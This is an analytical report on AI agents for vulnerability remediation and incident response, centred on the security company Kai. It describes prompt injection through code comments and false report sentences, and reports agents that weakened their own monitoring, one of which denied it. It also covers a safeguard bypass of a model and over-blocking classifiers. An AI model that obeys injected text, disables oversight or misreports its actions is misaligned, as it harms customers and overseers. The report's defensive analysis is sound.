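Sysdig, a cloud security company, demonstrated a larger saving. *Agentic vulnerability management, end to end* (Howard, 2026) describes how Sysdig's agents searched a backlog of 119,443 findings and traced 2,731 overdue ones to a single outdated base image. A person then approved a ticket asking the image's owner to upgrade it. The agents had analyzed the problem and written the ticket, but had not deployed the fix.

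### DARPA's competition

Whether 99% is realistic depends on the kind of fix. When the fix is a library upgrade, the library's maintainers have already written and probably tested it, and the main risk is breaking something else. Fixing a flaw in the customer's own code requires new code, as does a major upgrade that changes how the application must call the library. AI agents are much less reliable when they have to write new code.

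The largest early test was the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Seven teams built systems that searched real open-source software for planted flaws and repaired them without human help. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that in the August 2025 final, the teams together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43. They took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch and spent about $152 per task.

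Patches that passed the automatic checks were not always correct. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) gave the same 63 flaws to two simpler agents, one of them Anthropic's Claude Code, and had experts review every patch that passed. Of the passing patches, the experts rejected 38% of Claude Code's and 46% of the other agent's. One patch stopped a crash in an image library but made the library produce the wrong colors along the edges of pictures.

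The two highest-scoring teams did better, with about 16% and 21% of their patches wrong. A third team, Shellphish, had no incorrect patches but earned only about a third as many patch points as the winner. Zhang and colleagues think its perfect record was probably due to strict filtering, which included testing each patched program with unusual inputs for five minutes, and to which flaws it happened to patch. Auto Remediation faces a similar trade-off. If it passes more of its doubtful fixes to people, the fixes it handles itself will be more reliable, but it will save less work.

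### Newer results

Models have improved a great deal since that final, but their patches can still pass tests without being correct. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 agents in September on 213 flaws in C and C++ programs. Each agent received the code and an input that made the program crash.

The researchers judged the patches by stricter criteria than those used in most earlier tests. They generated many variations of the crashing input, since a patch may block one version of an attack but not another. They also ran harmless inputs through each patched program and compared the output with that of a correctly repaired copy. A patch had to pass both checks and the project's own tests.

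| Agent | Stops the original crash | Also stops the variations | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 44.1% |
| Average of all 11 agents | 83.1% | 65.9%* | 45.3% |

*Calculated from the study's published results.

The agents' most common mistake was to add a check where the program crashed, although the error began somewhere else. In the programming language mruby, one part of the program packed a list of values wrongly and another part crashed when reading it. The agent's patch stopped that crash, but a similar command could still trigger the flaw, and some other inputs now silently gave wrong answers. In another case, an agent stopped a crash by deleting the whole feature that caused it.

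When the researchers raised the spending limit from $5 to $25 per flaw, the best agent's score rose only from 59.2% to 61.5%.

These results probably understate what agents can do with ordinary flaws, because Shen and colleagues chose cases where the error was far from the crash, and stronger models have come out since. However, the agents were given an input that triggered each flaw. Kai's agents will often have to work without one, because scanner findings rarely include it.

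Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, found a similar gap on 112 real bugs, using older Claude models for their main experiments. Their example is a bug in PHP's `range()` function, which produces a list of values between two endpoints. Giving it the number 9.9 and an empty list made PHP crash. One possible patch rejects any such call unless both endpoints are text. It stops the crash and passes PHP's existing tests, but it also rejects the number 9.9 paired with the text "0", which PHP is supposed to accept. Only a new test, which PHP's developers wrote with their own fix, reveals the mistake.

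A customer usually won't have such a test, or a correctly repaired copy to compare with. Shen and colleagues suggest comparing the patched program with the old one on harmless inputs instead. This would catch many patches that break a feature, but it might also flag a correct patch that changes the program's behavior on purpose. It would be sensible for Kai to add this comparison if it doesn't already do it.

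For now, human review of new code seems necessary. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's source code, offers a tool called Agentic Autofix that writes a fix and then reruns the scanner and the project's tests, but the customer decides whether to accept the change. In an interview for *GitHub Agentic Autofix and the question of who owns a bad AI patch* (Zorz, 2026), GitHub's Marcelo Oliveira said that even an earlier version, which only suggested fixes, helped customers clear their backlogs four times as fast as people working alone. He also warned companies not to turn a backlog of alerts into a backlog of fixes waiting for review.

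### Cogent's levels of autonomy

Cogent lets each customer decide how much the software may do alone, and its *Autonomy levels in vulnerability management* describes six levels. "Production" here means the systems the business and its customers use.

| Level | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Scans for flaws | Everything else |
| 1 | Investigates findings and gathers context | Set priorities and assign the work |
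| 2 | Drafts tickets and finds the right team | Approve each ticket and make the repair |
| 3 | Writes the fix and tracks progress | Review the fix and apply it |
| 4 | Applies fixes to development and test systems | Approve changes to production |
| 5 | Applies fixes everywhere | Monitor, and step in when necessary |

Companies can choose different levels for different systems. Cogent suggests level 4 or 5 for development systems, where a mistake does little harm, level 3 for internal production systems, and level 2 or 3 for systems their customers use. It advises companies to check that the software investigates findings and identifies owners accurately before letting it do more, because automatic actions would amplify any errors.

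Customers can also set a confidence threshold, below which the software has to ask a person. Cogent's example is 95%, which would be too low for fixes at Kai's scale. Even if the software's confidence levels were perfectly accurate, up to 5% of the fixes just above the threshold would be bad, or up to 625 out of 12,500.

Cogent claims that large customers have cut their average time to fix critical flaws by 97%, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cogent Security launches autonomous vulnerability response tools as AI-assisted exploits outpace scanners* (2026). That would reduce a 60-day average to less than two days, for example, but the article doesn't give the customers' starting times or the levels they used.

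Cogent's suggestions allow the least automation where speed matters most. In our example, the public web server is the most urgent to fix, but a bad fix there would also do the most damage, so a person would have to approve the change. The company could reduce the delay by letting software apply a temporary, easily reversible measure, such as blocking compressed uploads, while someone reviews the permanent fix.

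Kai's commit-ready fixes correspond to level 3, since engineers still have to accept them. Fixes that Auto Remediation makes by itself would be level 4 or 5, depending on whether they reach production systems. Kai has not published a similar scale or said whether customers can set different limits for different machines. A customer should settle both points before turning the feature on, because a system allowed to repair only test machines carries far less risk than one that may change a public web server.

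## Detecting and containing attacks, in offices and in industrial plants

Auto Remediation deals with weaknesses before an attacker uses them. Kai also sells agents that catch attackers who are already inside, but it has published much less evidence of how well they work.

Between them, SiliconANGLE and CybersecTools say these agents handle nearly every step of the job, from writing detection rules to isolating machines and revoking credentials. But Kai's published results, such as the 250 million findings, mostly concern vulnerabilities, as do the survey and new feature that SecurityInfoWatch covered in July. Kai has not published how many attacks its agents have caught, how quickly they responded, or how often they isolated machines by mistake.

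### Writing a detection rule

Suppose the threat report from our earlier example explains how the criminal group exploits the compression library. The group uploads a specially made archive to a web server. When the server unpacks it, the flaw makes the server software start a command shell, a program that lets the attackers control the machine.

An agent could turn this into a detection rule in several ways. The simplest rule raises an alert when a server contacts one of the internet addresses in the report. It would raise few false alarms, but it would stop working once the group changed addresses. A broader rule raises an alert whenever web server software starts a command shell. This would also catch attacks by other groups, or through other flaws with the same effect, but it would flag more innocent activity.

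To tune the broader rule, the agent can run it on last month's logs. Suppose it matches 620 events, and 600 of them come from a backup script that the web server starts every night. An exception for the script would remove most of the false alarms, but an intruder who altered the script could then avoid detection. Applying the exception only while the script is unchanged would be safer. The agent should also try the attack on a test server, because a rule that never raises an alert may be broken.

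This kind of rule still works against attackers who use AI. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert from November 30, describes "numerous incidents" in the United States in which attackers used language-model agents to automate parts of an intrusion. These attackers work faster and pursue more targets, but they use the same techniques and exploit the same flaws as before. CISA also advises defenders to watch for sudden bursts of activity and disabled security tools. Watching for bursts makes sense if AI attacks are as noisy as Antova told Alspach they are.

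### Investigating an alert

A rule only produces an alert, and someone still has to find out what happened. In our earlier example, an accountant's account logged in from an unexpected country at two in the morning and opened files on 40 servers five minutes later.

An agent would collect records from several systems and put them in chronological order. It might find that someone registered a new phone for the account's login codes at 1:51, nine minutes before the foreign login, and that one of the 40 servers began sending data to an unfamiliar address at 2:20. Each event could have an innocent explanation, but together they look much more like an attack.

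The company can also use the sequence to decide what to contain. If the agent only revoked the accountant's password, the intruder's phone would still be registered and the server would keep sending data. The agent would also have to remove the phone, end the account's open sessions, isolate the server, and check the other 39.

Language models can do much of this searching. For example, *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) describes a system in which several models work together to query logs and add context to an alert, though its developers do not consider it fully autonomous.

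Some of the necessary knowledge isn't in the logs. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), researchers spent about 14 months in a university's SOC, building an AI companion and studying how analysts used it on live tickets. The analysts, mostly students, had to combine formal procedures with knowledge of the university's systems, users and recurring alerts. An agent in our example would similarly need to know that the finance department runs a large report at the end of each quarter.

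### Ten real alerts in 10,000

Suppose a company gets 10,000 alerts a day, of which 10 are real, and an AI system correctly classifies 99% of the real alerts and 99% of the harmless ones. On average, it flags 9.9 of the real alerts and about 100 of the harmless ones. Only about 9% of the flagged alerts are real, because harmless alerts are so much more common.

If the system isolated a machine for every flagged alert, it would cut off about 100 uncompromised machines a day. If each mistake took two hours of an employee's time and half an hour of a technician's, the company would lose 250 hours a day, the working time of about 31 people.

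That might still be worth it for laptops. The company would lose about 25 hours of work for each real alert the system acted on, and stopping a ransomware attack early could easily save more than that. But ten false isolations for every real one would be intolerable for servers that take customers' orders.

A second check can greatly improve precision if it relies on different evidence from the first. The table shows what happens if the system acts only when both checks point to an attack.

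| Checks | Real alerts flagged | Harmless alerts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check, 99% right | 9.9 | 99.9 | 9% |
| Adding an independent check, 90% right | 8.9 | 10.0 | 47% |
| Adding an independent check, 99% right | 9.8 | 1.0 | 91% |
| Adding a check that repeats half of the first check's false alarms | 9.8 | 50.0 | 16% |

The last row shows roughly what might happen if the company asked the same model to recheck the same logs. Finding out whether the accountant's laptop was at her home at two in the morning would be a much better second check. But with each additional check, the system can also dismiss a real attack. With the 90% check, it misses about one real alert a day.

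Checking takes time too. In the Mandiant case where one group handed its access to another, about 70 minutes passed before an attacker began working on the machine by hand, so a few minutes of checking would have made little difference. There is much less time to check when ransomware is already encrypting files.

A sensible compromise is to match the action to the strength of the evidence. At 9% precision, the agent could add monitoring, which disrupts almost no one. At 47%, it could make the accountant log in again, and at 91% it could isolate her laptop. Kai has not published how its agents choose between actions like these.

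### Tests of AI investigators

The closest test to this part of Kai's work comes from Amazon Web Services. In *SIR-Bench*, Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) replayed variations of 129 patterns from past security incidents in real cloud accounts. They then tested Amazon's own investigation agent on the resulting 794 cases, which had genuine logs and included 475 attacks and 319 harmless cases.

The agent caught 97.1% of the attacks and dismissed 73.4% of the false alarms. Amazon estimates that its experienced analysts catch 85% to 90% of attacks and dismiss 70% to 80% of false alarms. The comparison is rough because that estimate comes from the analysts' daily work under time pressure, not from the same cases.

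In the test, 84% of the cases the agent flagged were attacks, but 60% of all the cases were attacks. With the same error rates on our 10,000 alerts, the agent would flag about 2,670, of which fewer than 10 would be real attacks, a precision of 0.4%. Precision in practice would probably be higher, because the researchers made the harmless cases look suspicious, while a live queue contains many obvious false alarms. Even so, the agent would need much more evidence before it could safely isolate machines by itself.

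It did worst on alerts about malicious files running on a machine, dismissing only 48% of the harmless ones. Begimher and colleagues attribute this to a lack of logs from inside the machines. Collecting more logs might fix that problem, though a better model would not necessarily do so. Kai's agents also depend on what the customer's existing tools record.

The researchers also tested whether the agent had investigated or just repeated the alert in other words. Security engineers listed facts that it could find only by searching, such as which files an intruder had copied. In the real attacks, the agent found 42% of these facts. The score is approximate because software compared the wording of the agent's report with the engineers' list. An agent that recognizes an attack but misses half of what the attacker did may isolate one machine and leave the intruder on another.

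Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested a narrower Microsoft product with human analysts. The analysts judged emails that employees had reported as phishing (messages that try to trick people into giving up passwords or running harmful files). Some had help from Microsoft's agent, and a control group did not.

Analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, and their verdicts were 77% more accurate. Part of the gain in speed came from the agent putting the most suspicious emails first, which lets analysts find more malicious emails per minute even if their judgment stays the same. The accuracy figure suggests that the control group did badly. If the 77% is a relative increase in the share of correct verdicts, the control group was right at most 56% of the time, and stronger analysts would have gained less.

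Bono also found that the analysts did not automatically accept the agent's verdict that an email was malicious. That is encouraging for companies that keep people involved, but Kai wants to remove people from most of the process. It is also more important for people to catch the opposite mistake, when an agent labels a dangerous email harmless.

Both of those tests come from companies evaluating their own products. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) is a more independent study by researchers at Concordia University and Canada's defense research agency. It tested 11 language models on 135 alerts and on 25 incidents with 229 questions. The tasks were aimed at the level of a junior analyst. Newer models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 did much better than older ones, especially on complex tasks, but still left "a lot of room for improvement". Both models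 are now about a year old, so current ones probably do better.

The incidents came from public training exercises, which models may have seen during training. Jajodia and colleagues reworded the exercises to reduce this problem and tried the models on newer incidents. They also removed hints from the questions, for example by asking whether there was any evidence of scanning instead of asking for the address that scanned the network. The models still had a list of questions to follow, which an agent in a real investigation doesn't have. The tests also assumed that all the evidence was intact, but real intruders often delete logs.

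*SecRespond* (2026) tests a later stage, in which an agent examines a copy of a compromised machine's disk and writes an incident report. In all these tests, the AI produces a judgment or a report, so they provide little evidence about what happens when agents contain attacks by themselves, which is the most dangerous part of what Kai sells.

### Why industrial plants are different

Mistakenly isolating a system can stop or damage physical equipment in a plant, while in an office it mostly interrupts work. Kapoor, Kumar and Vardhan (2025) note in *Cyber security of OT networks* that attacks on plants similarly threaten physical infrastructure, as well as data.

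Suppose an agent detects suspicious traffic in a chemical plant and cuts off the controller that regulates a reactor's cooling from the network. The controller may keep following its last instructions, but the operators can no longer see the temperature it reports or change its settings. If the reactor then starts to overheat, a separate safety system should shut it down. An emergency shutdown can still ruin a batch or damage equipment, and people could be in danger if the safety system fails. Revoking an operator's password could similarly lock out the person who needs to react.

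False alarms are therefore much more harmful. Suppose a plant has 100 harmless alerts a day and no attacks all year. A system that was right 99% of the time would still isolate about one uncompromised machine a day. If each mistake stopped production for an hour, the plant would lose 365 hours, or about 15 days, of production that year.

Patching has a similar problem because installing a patch often requires a restart, and many plants run day and night for months. The equipment's manufacturer may also need to confirm that the patch won't interfere with the process. Companies therefore often save patches for a planned maintenance shutdown. If a plant shuts down once a year, a patch released at a random time waits six months on average, about four times the 43-day median in Verizon's study. Kai can prepare the patch faster, but that won't bring the shutdown forward. Until then, the plant has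 to rely on barriers between networks and on detecting attacks.

Even listing the machines takes care. An ordinary scanner sends messages to every device and studies the replies, but some old controllers slow down or crash when they receive messages they don't expect. Passive discovery, which listens to a copy of the normal network traffic, is often safer in a plant. However, it can miss devices that rarely communicate, and the traffic may not reveal which software version a device runs. CybersecTools reports that Kai finds unmanaged equipment passively in both IT and OT.

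*NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) reports on an August advisory about a hacking campaign against Siemens controllers in the United States. The hackers searched the internet for exposed controllers and used AI-generated scripts disguised as legitimate monitoring tools. This disguise would make automatic containment risky, because an agent that mistook a real monitoring tool for an attack could leave operators unable to see what their equipment was doing.

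### Official guidance on AI in OT

The most specific official advice is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which nine agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published in December 2025. It is voluntary and covers all uses of AI in OT, including maintenance and quality control. Several of its recommendations would limit what a product like Kai's can do in a plant.

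The agencies warn that language models can make things up and "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". They advise companies to limit AI's active control of OT unless a person is involved, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. They also want companies to compare a system's false positives with how often real events occur, as we did for the 10,000 alerts.

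The guidance places language models mostly in the business network, where they can analyze data from the plant. It recommends sending data out of the plant without giving the AI system permanent access back in, so that the system doesn't become a route for attackers. An agent on the outside of a one-way connection could detect an attack in the plant but could not isolate anything there, so someone inside would have to act on its warning.

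Data exposure is another problem for Kai. The agencies advise companies to minimize the sensitive data they share with AI models hosted by outside parties. They say network diagrams and asset inventories are highly valuable to attackers, and Kai's platform needs an accurate asset inventory to work well. Kai runs Claude in Amazon's cloud. The IEEE Computer Society, a professional association, notes that running agents locally keeps operational data inside the plant's security boundary but can be more expensive and complicated. An industrial customer should find out which data would leave the plant.

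The guidance allows some automatic defense, listing "autonomous defense for both OT and IT systems" as an example of what companies can run from the business network. It also recommends testing AI systems away from live equipment first, logging their actions under a separate identity, and keeping a way to return to manual operation or ordinary automation. Kai could in principle meet all of these conditions.

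In May, CISA (2026) and agencies from four allied countries released newer guidance on AI agents, which warns of unclear accountability and of agents gaining more access than intended. It isn't specific to OT, so the December document is still the better guide for plants.

### What Kai does inside plants

Public descriptions of Kai offer much better evidence that it observes plants than that it acts in them. Kovacs reported Kai's claim that its platform performs security tasks "autonomously and continuously" across IT and OT. The only OT task he named was finding unapproved equipment, which CybersecTools describes as passive. SiliconANGLE reported that Kai considers its platform ideal for companies with OT networks and that the platform can isolate machines, but did not report that it does so in plants. N47 wrote that Kai carries out actions from end to end "without human handoffs", but also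 gave no example from a plant.

Kai's customer list doesn't show whether Kai works on industrial equipment either. Energy, pharmaceutical and car companies have offices with thousands of ordinary computers as well as plants, and Kai could serve them without working on the controllers in their plants. The milestones from Chevron's program are unpublished, so they don't show whether Kai worked on industrial equipment there.

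Kai could reasonably start by acting only on office systems. Many attacks on plants begin there, so agents that quickly isolated an infected laptop could protect the plant without changing anything inside it. Kai could also cut the connection between the office and the plant during an attack, but only if the customer had already tested that the plant can run without it. Some plants get their production orders and recipes from office systems and might have to stop within hours of losing the connection.

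## Errors, attacks on the agents and human approval

Software that can isolate a machine or change a live server can do harm by mistake or because an attacker has taken control of it. A company can estimate the risk of mistakes from past results, but attackers look for cases that those results don't cover. Human approval reduces both risks but removes much of the speed that Kai sells.

### How an error spreads

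According to Anthropic, a single model error at Kai's scale affects the rest of the pipeline. It can leave a real vulnerability unfixed or assign a machine to the wrong place.

Suppose the platform handles each finding in five steps: reading the version, matching it to a known flaw, judging the danger, finding the owner and writing the fix. If each step is right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, all five are right about 95% of the time. About 610 of the 12,500 findings that probably remained in Kai's best-known case would then have at least one mistake.

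Later steps catch some of these mistakes. For example, an upgrade will fail if the package isn't on the machine. But later steps can also hide mistakes. If an agent records the wrong owner for our public web server, the wrong team gets the ticket and may close it because the machine isn't theirs. The platform might then mark the finding as resolved while the server is still open to attack.

Outdated records cause similar problems. Czarniak warns that an agent with access to a company's internal documents may find an old network diagram and confidently describe a protection that no longer exists. A second agent that checks that description against the same diagram will probably agree with it.

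### Why attackers would target the agents

A defending agent has to read text that attackers can influence. Server logs record what visitors send, and attackers write every word of a phishing email. The agent may also have permission, as few employees do, to revoke passwords, isolate machines or change code on thousands of systems.

A platform like Kai's also collects information that would help an intruder. It has a list of the flaws in a company's machines, ranked by how easily an attacker could reach each flaw and combine it with others. An intruder without that list might spend days finding out which machines have which flaws.

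In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in text that a language model will read, hoping the model will follow them. This can work because the model receives its operator's instructions and the material it is analyzing as one stream of text. Developers train models to tell the two apart, but no model does so perfectly.

Czarniak advises companies to treat even their own source code as untrusted, because comments and third-party components can contain hidden instructions to ignore vulnerabilities or leak secrets. In our earlier example, 2,200 machines had an affected version of the compression library. If a hidden instruction caused an agent to classify the flaw as harmless, the agent could dismiss all 2,200 findings at once, and no alarm would go off.

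An attacker may be able to mislead an agent without giving it an instruction. In Qian's tests of threat report extraction, one false sentence about a vulnerability misled the two cheaper models nearly every time. A filter for suspicious commands would miss such a sentence because it looks like any other statement in a report. The best protection is to check important facts against a source the attacker can't edit.

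Attackers can also keep trying. Suppose a filter blocks 99% of injection attempts and each attempt is independent. An attacker who tries 200 times has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. The 198 or so failures should reveal the attacker if a person or another program is watching for them.

### Mandiant's safeguards

Czarniak's guide is for companies that use agents to find and fix vulnerabilities, but most of its safeguards would also suit agents that respond to attacks.

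The first safeguard is to limit permissions. Each agent should have its own identity, tied to a person responsible for it, and only the access its job requires. Its credentials should expire quickly and work only on the code under review, so that an attacker who hijacks an agent repairing one application can't use it to alter another.

Limiting an agent's access doesn't prevent harm within its own job. An agent that sorts findings can dismiss the wrong ones without any extra access, and an agent that responds to stolen passwords has to be able to revoke them across the company. Kai could reduce the danger by dividing the work. For example, one agent could read threat reports and pass only a few fixed fields to another that can isolate machines. An instruction hidden in a report would then reach only the first agent, which can't act on it, though false facts could still get through in the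 fields.

Czarniak also recommends running agents in isolated containers without special privileges, so that a destructive command damages only the container. But a useful agent eventually has to affect something outside the container, and an attacker can exploit the same access. Add-ons are another weak point because a harmless one can later receive a malicious update. Companies should therefore monitor where an agent sends data while it runs, although Czarniak acknowledges that tracing sensitive data through a language model is still difficult.

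Input passes through two filters before it reaches the agent. The first applies fixed rules, and the second is a specialized model that looks for injected instructions and sensitive data. The second filter can catch wording that no rule covers, but it is a model like the agent, so it will miss some attacks.

For code, Czarniak wants agents to propose changes and a person to review them after automatic tests. This relies on the reviewer staying attentive. If one proposal in 1,000 were bad and each took two minutes to review, the reviewer would see a bad one about every 33 hours on average, and could easily miss it. The reviewer also needs to see some of the original evidence, because an attacker who controls the agent also controls its summary.

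Companies should log what each agent reads, its reasoning and its actions. For an automatic fix, the log should also include the model version, the test results and the name of the person who approved it. People can use logs to find out what went wrong, but usually too late to stop it, because at the speed Kai reports, its platform investigates about 210,000 findings a minute. An automatic limit would help more, such as one that stops the agents if they try to isolate more than 20 machines in an hour.

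Czarniak is stricter about containment, arguing that AI can help sort alerts and recommend a response but that fixed, tested software should carry it out. Kai's approach may be compatible with this, because its agents act through the customer's existing security products. Kai is close to Mandiant's advice if its agents can only choose from a short list of tested actions, but far from it if they can compose their own commands.

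Kai has not said publicly which of these its agents do or what permissions they need. Bolzoni told Anthropic that the platform's design preserves control and auditability. Amazon Bedrock's access controls cover the model, but they don't determine what an agent may do on a customer's servers.

### Two cases from October 2026

Neither of these cases involved Kai, but both show problems that its customers could face.

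In late October, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Futurism's November report on Binance's investigation described months of preparation, including fake job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal said the only new element was the use of Binance's own AI tool, since the other steps needed no AI.

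If Segal is right, good protection against ordinary deception might have stopped the theft before the AI tool mattered. But anyone who hijacks a company's tool can use whatever access the company has given it, so Kai's customers have good reason to ask how an attacker with one employee's login could misuse the platform.

The other case involved no attacker. On October 20, OpenAI described two incidents in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI thought the agents might have been harmlessly over-persistent, but it had no satisfying explanation.

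The obvious remedy is to stop agents from changing the systems that monitor them. This is harder for Kai because its agents are meant to tune customers' detection rules and move logs to cheaper storage. An agent told to reduce alerts could switch off an important rule that produces many of them and appear to have followed its instructions. Kai could require approval for any change that makes a rule less sensitive, and store its agents' own logs where they can't edit them. The false denial is also a reason not to rely on an agent's account of its own actions.

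### Dependence on Claude

Even a secure platform stops working properly if its language model is unavailable. The simplest cause is an outage, and a service that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. An outage hardly matters for sorting old findings, since the platform can catch up later. But an hour could be decisive during an attack, so containment should have a simpler fallback, such as fixed rules for the clearest cases and an alert to a person for the rest.

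Even when a model is running, it may refuse the work. Czarniak notes that many providers block or slow down automated security probing by default, and advises companies to arrange permission in advance. In the Hugging Face breach, commercial models refused to do much of the analysis when the defenders needed it.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains why some refusals are deliberate. Smaller AI systems called classifiers examine requests to the company's models and block those that look dangerous. Anthropic also sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. It made this safety margin wider for Claude Fable 5 than for any earlier model. As an example, Anthropic cites requests to find security vulnerabilities, which the classifiers block even though the purpose could be defensive.

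Even a small refusal rate could matter a lot at Kai's scale. Suppose the harness sorts 250 million findings into 2.5 million groups and sends one request for each group. If the classifiers blocked 0.1% of the requests, 2,500 groups containing 250,000 findings would get no answer. Requests that contain real attack code would probably be blocked more often than others, because they are the most likely to look dangerous. If the harness treated a missing answer as "no danger found", it would dismiss some of the most important findings.

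A government order can also cut off access to an AI model. Kahn (2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*) reported that on June 12 the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its newest and most capable models. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone, three days after releasing them.

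The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic later found that much weaker models could do the same, and called it routine defensive work. That is only Anthropic's side of the dispute, but Kai's agents do similar work every day.

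Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported that the government eased its controls in stages. It first let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos, then lifted the controls on June 30. Fable returned to Anthropic's own services on July 1. Customers who reached Fable through Google, Microsoft or Amazon, where Kai gets Claude, had to wait longer.

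The order probably had little or no effect on Kai. The case study mentions only Sonnet and Opus, and according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order left all of the company's other models available. But a similar order covering Sonnet and Opus would have removed the part of Kai's platform that handles messy and conflicting data.

A customer like the company in our first example, whose scanners produce 250 findings a day that need investigation, would have accumulated 3,000 findings over the 12 working days from June 15 to June 30. Ten analysts clearing 20 each a day would need 15 days to catch up, and the company may no longer employ that many.

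Anthropic has since promised to give the government earlier access to new models for testing. This should make sudden orders less likely, but the government can still issue them. Bove notes that the possibility of the government turning the models off also creates uncertainty about Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public.

Defense contractors may face a different restriction on using Kai, because its platform uses Claude. Kahn reported that in March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and prohibited defense contractors from using its models for government contracts. Anthropic was challenging the decision in court. A contractor would need to check whether the restriction still applies before putting systems used for Pentagon contracts on the platform.

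Some other security companies now spread this risk by combining several models. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) gives the example of Aisle, which uses its own models alongside others. Phil Venables, a former security chief at Google Cloud, told Axios that companies without access to Mythos could find plenty of vulnerabilities in their code with GPT, Opus or Gemini.

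Kai has not named a backup model or supplier, and Bolzoni counted having fewer vendors as an advantage. Kai chose Claude based on side-by-side tests, and repeating them on a replacement would make a switch easier. Bedrock also offers models from other companies, so Kai might not have to send the data to another cloud. But a new model can make different mistakes, which would be harder to handle if Kai discovered them during an emergency.

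Even without an emergency, suppliers update and retire models. Czarniak recommends locking the version in use, so that it can't change unnoticed, and running a standard set of tests before moving to the next one. Kai would benefit from regularly running the same tests on a second company's model.

### Kai's survey of security chiefs

Kai's survey of 500 CISOs at large companies provides some evidence of how much human approval companies want. Wakefield Research ran the survey in four markets between June 15 and June 29, 2026.

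Sixty percent of the CISOs said they needed more than a week to patch a critical flaw. Campus Technology reported that 63% thought attackers were ahead, while 18% chose defenders. Yet SecurityInfoWatch reported that 89% considered their organizations prepared for AI-driven attacks, though only 28% said "very prepared".

Kai benefits if these answers make companies worry about manual work. It publicized the survey together with Auto Remediation, and in August Cybercrime Magazine presented the results next to Antova's argument that autonomous defense is "the only chance that we have". Kai's interest is a reason to look closely at the survey questions, though it doesn't make the answers false.

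Of the companies surveyed, 32% already permit automated remediation. SecurityInfoWatch describes this as automated actions, and Campus Technology adds that they happen without human approval. Under either description, the actions need not involve AI. A company that lets a script update its web browsers every night could truthfully answer yes, even if it would never let a language model make changes to a server. So at most 32% of these companies let AI agents make repairs alone, and the true share could be much lower.

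In the same survey, 52% of the CISOs cited a lack of trust in automated decisions as a barrier to more automation, 43% cited governance and compliance, 38% cited skills and 21% cited budget. These figures add up to 154%, so the CISOs could evidently choose more than one barrier. Both articles call trust the "biggest" barrier. It was the most common answer, but the 52% who chose it didn't necessarily consider it their main problem.

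Kai treats distrust as something for the industry to overcome, but it may also be good judgment. Kai has published neither its recall nor how often its fixes fail, and a careful CISO would want both figures before removing human approval. Fifty-two percent also said they would be more confident if they could audit and understand the decisions.

SecurityInfoWatch reported that 35% of the CISOs described their vulnerability management as "mostly or primarily" machine-led. Campus Technology reported that 6%, or about 30 of the 500 surveyed, called it "primarily" machine-led. The two figures would be consistent if the other 29% chose "mostly". The 35% and the 65% who said the work was at least half manual also add up to 100%. The CISOs expect the 35% to reach 45% within 12 to 18 months, a moderate rise for a period in which Antova expects defenders to gain a permanent advantage.

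Surveys by other security vendors give very different numbers, mostly because their questions differed. Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* covers more than 1,500 people in 14 countries. 14% said that AI in their SOC could act independently, including some remediation actions, while 70% said it could act with human approval. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, reported from the same survey that 74% were limiting what AI could do alone until its decisions became easier to explain.

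Absolute Security's *The State of Enterprise Cyber Resilience Research Series* reports that 83% of 1,001 CISOs in the United States and Britain were testing or using AI agents in security operations, but only 4% called their organizations "broadly autonomous". Most of the organizations took six to 20 days to close a critical vulnerability, which is consistent with Kai's survey. By contrast, CIO Influence's *Adopting Agentic AI is a Priority for 87% of Security Teams* reports that 77% of security professionals surveyed by Ivanti, a software company, had "some level of comfort" with agents acting without human review.

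| Survey | Who answered | What they said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ivanti | More than 1,200 security professionals | They have some comfort with agents acting without review | 77% |
| Kai | 500 CISOs | They permit automated remediation without approval | 32% |
| Darktrace | More than 1,500 security leaders and staff | AI in their SOC can act independently | 14% |
| Kai | 500 CISOs | Their vulnerability management is primarily machine-led | 6% |
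| Absolute Security | 1,001 CISOs | Their organization is broadly autonomous | 4% |

Ivanti asked about attitudes, and someone can be somewhat comfortable with an idea without having tried it. Darktrace's question is the closest to the one behind Kai's 32%, but it specifies AI and concerns the SOC, where a mistaken action can cut off an employee at once. Darktrace found that 18% of executives believed their AI had this much freedom, compared with 14% of all respondents, so seniority explains at most four of the 18 points between the two surveys.

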